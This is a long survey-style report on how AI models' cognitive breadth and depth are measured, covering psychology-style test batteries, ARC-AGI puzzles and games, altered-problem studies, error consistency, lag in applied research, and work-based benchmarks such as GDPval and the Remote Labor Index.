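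*AwarenessBench* (2026) compares models with groups of people who have at least a secondary education. The gap between scores on the best and worst cognitive functions averaged 9.44 points for the human groups and 45.27 for the models. Leading models matched or exceeded people on many functions but lagged in metacognition and self-awareness. These weaknesses fit the prediction by Mineault, Griffiths and Escola that models would be weak at monitoring their own thinking.

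However, the real difference in evenness is probably smaller than the difference between those two numbers, because each human figure describes a group, while each model is an individual. If one person scores 80 and 40 on two functions and another scores 40 and 80, each has a gap of 40 points, but their group average is 60 on both functions, with no gap. A fair comparison would calculate each person's gap first and then average the gaps.

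*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave 54 open models text versions of 13 classic psychology experiments and compared their results with the original human data. In one, the n-back task, a person sees a series of items and must say whether the current one matches the item n steps earlier. People sometimes mistake a lure, an item that appeared recently but at the wrong distance, for a match. The models also responded to lures more than to comparable control items, but they raised far more false alarms than people did on ordinary items that matched nothing. In another test, most models, even some that answered accurately, always bet the same amount on their answers, so their bets contained no information about whether they were right.

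*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a similar result, using tests adapted from those doctors use to assess brain function. The leading models did well on the basic text versions but struggled with images and with more complex versions, and people and models failed at different parts of the same tasks. Because only 11 people took part, the study is better evidence that people and models make different kinds of errors than it is of the exact gap in ability. Overall scores are harder to interpret as a result, since a model that matches people on average may still fail where they would not.

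Hou and colleagues also tested whether human cognitive categories fit models. If they do, a model's score on one memory task should predict its score on another better than its score on an unrelated task does. But grouping tasks by cognitive category did not reliably predict scores better than random groups of the same size. Larger models scored higher on the main dimension but were not consistently closer to people. The study covers only open models and 13 tasks, but it suggests that a profile built on human categories can correctly show that a model is worse than people at a set of memory tasks and still poorly predict how the model will do on another memory task.

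### Rating tasks by the abilities they demand

A different method, ADeLe ("AI evaluation with Demand Levels"), starts by rating how much of each ability a task requires. Lexin Zhou and colleagues published it in *Nature* in 2026, after a first version in March 2025. According to the ADeLe Team, it uses 18 scales, including attention, comprehension, logical reasoning, metacognition and several kinds of knowledge. Experts helped write a rubric that defines the levels of each scale.

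A question might require level 4 in logical reasoning, level 2 in knowledge of natural science and level 1 in attention (invented ratings). Once thousands of questions are rated this way, researchers can plot how often a model succeeds at each level of each scale. A model that nearly always succeeds at level 2 of logical reasoning but rarely at level 4 has a limit between those levels. The 18 curves, one for each scale, make up the model's profile. The team compares this profile with the demands of a new question to predict whether the model will answer correctly.

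The team tested these predictions on 15 models, from the small Babbage-002 to OpenAI's o1. It measured accuracy with AUROC, the probability that the method predicts a higher chance of success for a random question the model got right than for a random one it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The average was 0.82 for new questions from tasks the method had seen and 0.80 for questions from unseen tasks. For GPT-4o, the figures were 0.88 and 0.85. The small drop suggests that the scales measure something that carries over across tasks.

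ADeLe's predictive success is compatible with the result from Hou and colleagues, who grouped tasks by type. ADeLe also rates how demanding each question is, and a model may pass an easy memory question and fail a hard one. Some of ADeLe's success may come from difficulty in general. The ADeLe Team reports that one scale, the time a task would take a person, was very predictive by itself, but that the other scales improved the predictions substantially.

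The team also used the ratings to check what benchmarks measure. For each of 14 benchmarks, it listed the abilities the designers claimed to test and the abilities the questions did test, then calculated what share of all the abilities listed appeared on both lists. SciBench, a set of science problems, had the highest share, at 40%. Nine benchmarks, including versions of the SAT and the law-school entrance exam, had 0%. A profile that takes its "reasoning" score from a benchmark with "reasoning" in its name may therefore describe a different ability, although these figures depend on accepting the team's own scales.

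ADeLe compares models with the demands of tasks rather than with a sample of people, so its profiles don't show whether a model is above the human median. The published results cover models only up to early 2025, and the quality of the ratings varies between abilities. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) had two models, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, rate tasks on its own set of 18 abilities. Their ratings did not agree reliably for attention and inhibitory control, or for prospective memory (remembering to do something later), so the researchers removed both abilities before reducing the list to eight. Attention is one of the faculties for which Google wanted new tests, and this disagreement shows that it can be hard even to decide which tasks require it.

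### A four-axis model with human tiers

In September 2026, researchers extended the approach behind the Epoch Capabilities Index from one dimension to four. They placed people on the same scales by treating nine human tiers, from average people to committees of experts, as additional test-takers. One dimension could not fit both people and models, because most people score almost perfectly on abstract visual puzzles and close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern.

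In the extended model, each test-taker has four abilities, θ₁ to θ₄, and each benchmark has four weights, a₁ to a₄, that determine how much it depends on each ability. In simplified form,

expected score = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d))),

where d is the benchmark's difficulty and c is the score from guessing. The abilities add up inside the exponent, so a strong one can make up for a weak one, as in an arithmetic mean. The researchers also tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its abilities at once, but the calculation did not settle on an answer.

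The researchers named each of the four axes after the benchmarks that depend on it most. Four axes predicted held-out scores much better than one. When Zhu and Kearns studied models alone, extra dimensions improved predictions only slightly. Including people, and the puzzles that people find easy, may therefore have revealed differences that don't show up when models are compared only with each other.

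| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best models in late August 2026 | Projected crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | questions on chemistry, biology and advanced mathematics | above all nine tiers | already passed |
| Agentic capabilities | long software and freelance tasks | about level with skilled generalists | committees of experts by mid-2027 |
| Fluid intelligence | abstract and visual puzzles | above average people, below experts | domain experts by spring 2027, top performers by mid-2028 |
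| Older question-answering tests | simple reading and science questions | below people, but current models were not tested | none |

Models' lead over people is best supported in science, where the probability that they have passed each human tier is 85–95%. On a set of chemistry questions, experts scored 43% and the best model scored 81%. On GPQA Diamond, experts scored 81% and the best model scored 95%. But these tests reward wide recall, and every model on this axis since 2023 has been above the human tiers. That includes GPT-4-era models, which could not do scientific research better than a committee of experts, so a lead on this axis does not show that today's models can.

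The projected dates assume that progress will continue at the rate of the previous year and a half. They also depend on sparse data, since only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark had a score, and the average test-taker had about six scores. Many combinations of abilities and weights explained those scores equally well, and repeated runs of the calculation produced different axes.

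The researchers added two assumptions to get a consistent answer. The first, which the data could not override, was that domain experts are at least as good as skilled generalists on every axis, and committees at least as good as their members. The second was a weaker expectation that each new model in a family improves on the last. The assumption about experts is reasonable for chemistry but less clearly so for visual puzzles, since a doctorate in biology may not help someone continue a pattern of coloured squares. This assumption may therefore explain part of the human lead over models in fluid reasoning, and may also affect the date on which models reach the experts.

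Even with both assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human tiers differently, and they fitted the scores as well as the other six, which supplied the dates in the table. In those four runs, people were much lower on the agentic axis, so models would soon pass every tier. The four runs also put the best models below the average person in fluid reasoning, rather than above, as in the other six. The human tiers for agentic work are based on only a handful of measurements, so testing more people on long tasks would probably reduce the uncertainty in these dates more than testing more models.

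## Tests with new and altered problems

Comparisons with people assume that a high score reflects ability and not just practice on similar questions. Many critics doubt this. A model trains on much of the public internet and then on large numbers of problems with checkable answers, so it may have trained on something very close to a benchmark question. If that explains its score, a model can outperform 90% of skilled people on a benchmark and still lack depth in the subject, because its performance would drop if the questions changed.

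Suppose two models both score 95% on a set of school mathematics problems, one by using a general method and the other by recalling memorized solutions to the common versions. More questions from the same set can't distinguish them, but changing the numbers might, since only the model that relies on memory should do worse. Researchers therefore test models on altered versions of familiar problems and on entirely new kinds of problems. The alterations must not make the problems harder for someone who understands them, because then a model with a general method could also score lower.

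### Skill and the efficiency of acquiring it

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because a developer can make a system reach almost any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given the knowledge and experience it starts with. If two beginners reach the same chess rating, one after 100 games and the other after 10,000, the first learned more efficiently.

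Morris and colleagues define performance as skill, so a model could rank high on both performance and generality and still learn inefficiently. This hardly matters to someone who wants a tax return prepared, but it matters more for progress toward general competence, because an inefficient learner needs new training data for every new kind of work. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, defines AGI in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

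### Puzzles on coloured grids

Chollet's 2019 benchmark, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles on grids of up to 30 by 30 coloured cells. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after a change. The solver must infer the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. A rule might be to fill every closed shape with red. The puzzles require only basic notions such as objects and symmetry, and each has its own rule, so memorizing one solution doesn't help with the next puzzle. People take about 30 seconds on average to solve a puzzle.

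The winner of the first ARC competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models that answered without step-by-step reasoning did poorly regardless of size. According to ARC Prize (2024), the best score rose from 33% to 55.5% during the 2024 competition. Much of that progress came from test-time training, which briefly trains a model on each puzzle's examples before it answers. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3, whose training had included some of the public puzzles, scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation.

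ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with the same format but rules that combine several steps. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that people succeeded in 62% of 13,405 attempts. When the benchmark launched, Claude 3.7 scored 0.0%, DeepSeek-R1 0.3% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 1.3%, according to eWeek. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports a top score of 24% among the 1,455 teams in the 2025 competition. Many entrants used a program that repeatedly revised its solution to each puzzle. Google reported 45.1% for Gemini 3 Deep Think in November 2025.

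The foundation believes practice explains some of this progress. The hidden puzzles resemble the public ones and a computer can check the answers, so a developer could have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, and train on the reasoning that led to correct solutions. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the foundation presented the grids as numbers and didn't mention ARC or any colours. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches the benchmark's colour scheme.

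This strongly suggests that ARC puzzles were in the training data, but gives little indication of how much they raised the score. The public puzzles are easy to find online, and knowing the colours doesn't solve a new puzzle. Still, enough practice material can turn a test of efficient learning into another test of skill.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and has a few controls but no instructions. The player must experiment to discover what the controls do, how the game works and what counts as winning. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. Of the 135 games, 25 are public. The 110 private games are harder and mostly use different mechanics, so that practice on the public ones helps less.

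The score measures how many actions a model needs compared with people. If a typical successful person finishes a level in h actions and the model needs a, then

level score = (h / a)²,

with a cap for models that are much faster than people. If people need 10 actions, a model that also needs 10 scores 100%, one that needs 20 scores 25% and one that needs 100 scores 1%. Unfinished levels score zero, and later levels count for more. Thinking between actions is free.

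A model could therefore total 63% by finishing every level with about 26% more actions than people, or by matching people on some levels and never finishing others, so the score is not the share of levels solved. The foundation's observations are closer to the second pattern, since models that work out a game usually play it about as efficiently as people do.

The foundation claims that humans can solve 100% of the games, but a typical person can't solve them all. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation included it only if at least two of them completed every level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's records that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

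At launch the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. In July OpenAI reported official scores of 0.4% for GPT-5.5 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and investigated why they were so low. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Sol still had access to recent moves and its own brief notes, but had to work out the game again on every turn.

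OpenAI changed two settings, keeping the private reasoning and using compaction, which summarises older parts of a long history instead of deleting them. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but neither change gave Sol any hint about the games, and ChatGPT uses the same settings.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

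In September, the ARC Prize Foundation tested GPT-6 Astra on private games in two ways. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results at each reasoning effort setting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

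The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same simple interface, and the model retains only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness preserves Astra's private reasoning and uses OpenAI's compaction. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness with Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the like-for-like comparison, with both models on the Standard harness, is 62.7% to 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement in about two months.

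The model and the games were the same, so an inability to work out the rules can't explain the gap between 62.7% and 99.9%. Astra learned almost every game when it had good memory, but without it was much worse at deciding which discoveries to write down for later. More reasoning could not fully make up for this, since the maximum setting on the Standard harness scored far below the lowest result on the other harness. Preserved reasoning may also be only part of the explanation, because the score still rose by 61.5 points with reasoning effort set to none, when there should have been little reasoning to preserve.

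ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games on the Standard harness, and will publish both scores from now on. We think 62.7% is the better figure for comparing developers, and 99.9% is better for comparing Astra with people, because people also remember their thoughts from one move to the next.

Hand-built harnesses, by contrast, can contain a person's ideas about how to solve the games. In one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one that researchers had developed on three public games. In another game, it scored 0.0% with and without the harness. Strands Agents, a maker of harness software, claims 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 with its own harness, compared with an official score of 30.16%. Such self-reported results are hard to interpret. The foundation released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

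### How efficiently Astra learned

On the Provider Adapter harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The foundation had expected models to need far more exploration than people, even when the models succeeded. The human baseline is demanding because it is the median for only those people who finished the level.

By Chollet's standard, this is much better evidence of general ability than a high exam score, but it has two important limits. First, actions are only one of the resources that learning uses. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game, while the foundation paid people about $13 per attempt before bonuses. Second, the score ignores what a model practised before the test. If OpenAI had trained Astra on thousands of similar games, some of its efficiency would come from that experience.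 The private games are designed to be unlike the public ones, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

The games are also much simpler than most real situations. They have fixed rules and a definite goal, and the same action in the same state always has the same result. The foundation gives these limits as reasons for not calling Astra AGI. In OpenAI's announcement, however, the foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, praised how efficiently Astra learns to handle new environments. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, is impressed that Astra builds symbolic descriptions of the games. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he considers how robust this ability is to be the key unknown, and he expects many problems on open-ended tasks.

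In November 2026, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, but that users complained of failures elsewhere. The importance of the score depends on which harness produced it. It would be a gain of 0.1 points over GPT-6 Astra's Provider Adapter result, but 37 points over its Standard result. Either way, the benchmark can no longer show much further improvement on that harness.

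*Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) suggests that researchers could learn more from such tasks by making controlled changes to a puzzle and checking whether a model still applies the same idea. A model that solves a puzzle but fails a trivial variation probably didn't understand the rule. In games, researchers could check whether a model revises its beliefs when the evidence changes.

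### Small changes to familiar problems

In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple took 100 school mathematics problems from GSM8K and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers, making 50 test sets of 100 problems. They tested 25 models. Many smaller models did noticeably worse on some sets than on others, while GPT-4o scored about 95% on both the original and the altered problems. With only 100 original problems, a score of 95% has a standard error of about two points, so small drops may be due to chance.

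A second change, adding a sentence that seemed relevant but did not affect the answer, lowered scores much more. A problem about counting kiwis, for example, mentioned that five of them were smaller than average, and some models subtracted five. GPT-4o's score fell to about 63%. The reasoning model o1-preview fell from about 95% to 77%, and the worst-affected model lost about 65%. The study did not test people, who might also assume that the detail was included for a reason. But if a model understood the question, it is hard to explain why it would subtract the small kiwis.

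*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, varied the size of a problem instead of its wording. Its four puzzles included the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves and 10 need 1,023. Reasoning models solved small versions but failed completely beyond a certain size, even when the prompt included the method. As they approached that size, they also began to reason less, although they had not reached their output limit.

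Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve a 31-move Tower of Hanoi puzzle but failed an 11-move river-crossing puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the river-crossing puzzle is rarer in training data. If so, performance depends more on familiarity than on the length of the solution, which would fit the charge of shallowness.

Alex Lawsen published a short reply that identified a real error in the study, though he later described the reply as a joke that had gone viral. Some of the larger river-crossing puzzles had no solution, and the study had marked models wrong for not solving them. Lawsen also argued that the longest Tower of Hanoi solutions exceeded the limit on a model's output. When he asked models for a program that would print the moves, they could write one for 15 disks.

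The output limit explains only some of the failures. If each move takes about 10 tokens, a solution for 10 disks takes about 10,000 tokens, well below the limit of 64,000, while a solution for 13 disks would take about 82,000. The models were already failing at around 10 disks, and occasional slips could explain much of this. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right would complete 31 moves without an error 97% of the time, but 1,023 moves only 36% of the time and 8,191 moves almost never. The rate of complete solutions can therefore fall suddenly even if reasoning doesn't, although slips would not explain why the models reasoned less.

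*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, repeated the tests on two of the puzzles. Models easily solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs of travellers once the researchers used only solvable versions, so the original collapse on that puzzle was an artifact of including unsolvable ones. Models still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when allowed to solve it in stages, which means the collapse there was at least partly real.

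Marina Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether models can use concepts that they can explain. In 2025 they coined the term "Potemkin understanding" for cases where a model correctly answers questions that would show understanding in a person, but then makes mistakes that no person who understood the concept would make. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained a rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that it didn't.

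"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time. When a definition was correct, the researchers asked the model to classify examples, write new ones and edit existing ones. The failure rate was 0.55 for classification and 0.40 for each of the other two tasks, on a scale where guessing gives 1 for classification. These results are a direct objection to ability profiles based on human tests. A correct definition is good evidence that a student understands a concept because students who can define it can usually apply it. That connection was much weaker for these models.

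All three original studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, so they can't show whether the weaknesses remain in the leading models of 2026. Some evidence suggests that at least one weakness has shrunk. In *GSM-Symbolic*, the irrelevant sentence lowered o1-preview's score by little more than half as many points as GPT-4o's. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are also hard to reconcile with a general inability to carry out long plans, since in one game it was still tracking positions in its notes at frame 708. But altered questions still expose problems, such as guessing on incomplete exam questions in *RealFin* (2026).

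### Systematic and inconsistent errors

A model that fails a problem may give the same wrong answer every time or a different answer on each attempt. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate these two kinds of error with a standard formula:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the correct one, and variance measures how widely its answers scatter around that average. Here, "incoherence" means the share of error that comes from variance. Suppose the correct answer is 10. A model that always answers 14 has a squared bias of 16 and no variance, so its incoherence is 0. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half has no bias and a variance of 16, so its incoherence is 1. Both models have the same total error of 16.

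Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 on academic questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. As the models reasoned for longer or took more actions, a larger share of their errors was inconsistent. This was also true when a model happened to reason for longer than usual on the same problem, so difficulty can't be the whole explanation. But a model may reason for longer because it is already confused.

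Larger models' errors were more consistent on easy tasks, but on hard tasks size either made no difference or increased the inconsistent share of their errors. In a separate experiment, small networks learned to imitate a procedure for finding the minimum of a function. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance, meaning that they improved faster at aiming for the minimum than at reaching it reliably.

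A model can become more reliable even as the share of its error that comes from inconsistency grows. If its total error falls from 20 to 5 while its variance falls from 10 to 4, that share rises from 50% to 80%. The models in the study date from the summer of 2025, and the method only works where there is a definite correct answer.

Inconsistent errors make a model's depth harder to define. A model that solves a problem on some attempts has more of the relevant ability than one that never does, and repeated attempts can bring that ability out. If a model answers a question with two possible answers correctly 60% of the time, taking the majority answer from five independent attempts would raise its accuracy to about 68%, and using 25 attempts would raise it to about 85%. Voting would not help a model that always gave the same wrong answer. Hägele and colleagues confirmed that combining attempts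 reduces inconsistency, but noted that this may be impractical when actions are irreversible.

On long tasks that allow only one attempt, a 60% success rate falls short of expert performance. METR's 80% time horizons, which are much shorter than its 50% horizons, reflect the same problem. Models may therefore be deep in that they can often solve difficult problems, but shallower when a user needs the right answer every time.

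### Research on outdated models

Research on models' weaknesses quickly goes out of date. If a study had tested the leading models on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 and been published in September, it would have reported a best score of 0.5% in the same month that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. *The Illusion of Thinking* tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is as far behind Astra on the ECI as GPT-4 was behind GPT-5.

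Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, measured how far the models tested in applied research lag behind the best available. They searched for papers on language models published between January 2022 and April 2026 and identified 18,574 that evaluated a model in an applied field such as medicine, law or education. For 12,668 of these, they could compare the tested model's ECI with that of the best model publicly available at the time. The median gap was 10.45 points, or about nine months of progress at the recent rate, and it was growing by about four points a year.

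The size of this gap is less certain than its existence, because only 18.4% of the papers with full text available gave the date of the test and Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate most dates. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a known ECI, the median gap was only 3.52 points, or about three months. Researchers who report dates may be more careful about which models they test, so the typical gap could lie between the two figures. Neither figure includes the delay between a test and someone reading about it.

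Some of the gap comes from cost, because researchers often test a smaller, cheaper model when a stronger one from the same family is available, such as GPT-4o mini instead of GPT-4o. They also fail to report settings that can change the result. Only 21.2% of full-text papers on reasoning models stated whether reasoning was switched on. An estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" or language models in general instead of the models tested. A doctor who reads that "AI fails at diagnosis" may not realise that the study used an old, cheap model without reasoning or web search.

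The audit found no statistically significant difference between favourable and unfavourable findings, so it doesn't show that critics rely on older models more than enthusiasts do. But old unfavourable findings probably mislead readers more than old favourable ones, because later models usually keep an older model's abilities and often lose its weaknesses. Margondai and colleagues, for example, list genuinely new problems among the areas where people retain a decisive advantage, and cite ARC-AGI-2 scores from 2025.

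Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the studies with newer models, and they warn that how far a study's model lagged behind the best one does not show how wrong the study's findings are. A failure that researchers found in 2024 may still occur in 2026, but researchers would have to repeat the test to find out.

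## Performance on realistic and paid work

Benchmark questions leave out much of what makes a job hard, such as reading a client's files, deciding what matters in them and delivering work the client can use. Several groups have therefore tested models on tasks that resemble real jobs, or on projects that someone once paid for. Such a study provides evidence about breadth if it covers many occupations or domains, and about depth if it checks whether the finished work meets a professional standard.

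### The consultants' experiment

The phrase "jagged frontier" comes from a field experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned the consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after a short introduction to using it.

About half of the consultants worked on 18 tasks involved in developing a new shoe for a neglected market, from brainstorming ideas to writing a press release. Those with GPT-4 completed 12% more tasks and worked 25% faster, and graders rated the quality of their work more than 40% higher. Consultants who had done worse on an initial test gained the most.

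The other consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and interview notes. The spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but the interviews had details that changed the answer. About 84% of those without AI got it right, compared with 60–70% of those with GPT-4.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues chose the second task because they expected GPT-4 to fail at it. The experiment therefore showed that such tasks exist and that professionals may not notice when they are doing one, but it did not measure how common these tasks are. It also tested consultants working with GPT-4, so some of the loss came from consultants trusting a bad answer.

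Ethan Mollick, a coauthor of the experiment, tried Claude Fable 5.2 before its release in November 2026. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he calls it "almost" AGI, defining AGI as an AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He still finds important gaps, but says they are harder to describe because they are no longer about simple errors or hallucinations. When he asked for a business that would earn $20,000 a year, the model screened 22 ideas and read public agendas from 201 local governments to write the first issues of a newsletter for equipment sales representatives. The model did a lot of competent work, but this doesn't show that the business would make money. Mollick also picked the challenges himself, so judging the breadth of the model's competence requires a more systematic sample of work.

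### GDPval

The broadest such sample is OpenAI's *GDPval* benchmark (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). It covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and film editors, from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output. Within each sector, these are the occupations that earn the most in total and consist mainly of digital tasks. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks per occupation, based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, usually some reference files, and a deliverable such as a report or a spreadsheet, and takes an expert about seven hours on average.

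Other experts in the same occupation compare the model's deliverable with a human expert's, without being told which is which, and choose the better one or declare a tie. In the first results, on a subset of 220 tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6% of comparisons. By February 2026 the best score was GPT-5.2 Pro's 74% (60% wins and 14% ties), according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026).

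Work that loses a comparison can still be useful. Additional experts examined a sample of GPT-5's losing deliverables and rated about half as acceptable but weaker than the human's, and 23% as better than the human's. They rated 29% as bad or worse, including 3% that would have been catastrophic in real use, such as a wrong diagnosis.

Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated how good a model must be before it saves an expert time. Suppose the expert tries the model once, reviews the result, and does the whole task alone if it isn't good enough. Then

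expected time = M + R + (1 − w)H,

where M is the model's working time, R is the review time, H is the time the expert needs alone and w is the model's win rate. H averaged 404 minutes and R averaged 109. GPT-5 took only about 4.5 minutes, which is 90 times faster than the expert. But with its win rate of 39%, the whole procedure takes about 360 minutes, a saving of just 11%. GPT-4o won 12.5% of the time, and trying it would have wasted more time than it saved.

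The break-even point for a model as fast as GPT-5 is a win rate of 28%. At 74%, with ties counted as good enough and no change in review time, the expert would finish in a little over half the time the task would take without the model. The calculation does not account for serious mistakes that the reviewer misses. Margondai and colleagues also object to comparisons that count only the model's running time, because such comparisons ignore the work of specifying the task and checking the result.

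GDPval is better evidence of breadth across the whole sample than of performance in any one occupation. Models came close to experts in some sectors, including government and retail, and did badly in others. But the 220 scored tasks include only five per occupation, so a model's apparent weakness in one occupation could be due to two or three unusual tasks.

### The Remote Labor Index

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built the Remote Labor Index (RLI) from 240 freelance projects, mostly from the platform Upwork. They bought examples of past work from freelancers, including the client's brief, the input files and the finished product. The projects range from animated advertisements and architectural drawings to data analysis and video games. On average they took the freelancers 28.9 hours and cost $633, though half took less than 11.5 hours. Three evaluators compare each AI deliverable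 with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

The best system in October 2025 was Manus, a commercial AI agent, which completed six of the projects (2.5%). These were cheaper than average, worth $1,720 together, or 1.2% of the total value. Across all the systems, evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of deliverables, missing parts in 35.7% and corrupted files in 17.6%. One video lasted eight seconds, although the client asked for eight minutes.

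Scores have since risen very quickly.

| Model | When reported | Projects completed |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% |

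The July scores come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the Fable 5.2 result comes from a 10 November ranking in a Dutch news article, Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026). Opus 5.5 and Astra differ by one project, while Fable 5.2 leads by about 48. Fable 5.2 is well ahead even allowing for the small sample (a 95% interval of roughly 35–48%).

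Part of the rise since 2025 comes from better test conditions. Brand and Burnham report that the original tests gave models an hour per project and little of the relevant software. By July, a model had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised its work until the work was satisfactory or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more per token. Better conditions can't explain the whole rise. Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% after an earlier round of improvements to the conditions, and GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 completed at most about half as many projects as Fable 5 under the July conditions.

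Fable 5's score also changed slightly. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, US export controls interrupted the test after 218 projects, and the first published score was 16.1%. Failing all the remaining projects would have lowered it to 14.6%.

### Why the two benchmarks disagree

In February 2026, the best model equalled or beat experts on 74% of GDPval comparisons, while the best model on the RLI completed 4% of projects. Depending on which figure they saw, readers might have concluded that models were competent in most office jobs or that they could do almost no paid work.

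| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of tasks | written by experts | past freelance projects |
| Range | 44 occupations | 23 categories of freelance work |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 28.9 hours |
| Typical deliverable | document, spreadsheet or slides | video, 3D model, graphics or audio |
| Information supplied | what the task requires | what the task requires |
| Standard | experts prefer it or call it a tie | a client would accept it as at least equal |

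Task length may not be the explanation. Within GDPval, the models won less often on longer tasks, but on the RLI, the Center for AI Safety found that success did not fall as projects got longer, and even rose slightly. The models still could not do some work that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music, but they took minutes to finish some programming and digital art that would take a person hours. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 completed only 15 and 20 projects, respectively, too few to rule out a modest decline in success on longer projects. Still, the RLI result is a reason not to apply METR's time horizons, which come mostly from software tasks, to paid work in general.

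Both benchmarks supply the necessary information, but the amount of context still affects scores on each. Patwardhan and colleagues cut the GDPval prompts to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the relevant data, and GPT-5 did worse. The APEX-Agents benchmark instead mixes the relevant files with irrelevant ones. Its tasks, from banking, consulting and law, take experts only about two hours, yet the best score in February was 30%. The irrelevant files may be one reason for the low score, though the designers also revised the tasks to make them harder for models.

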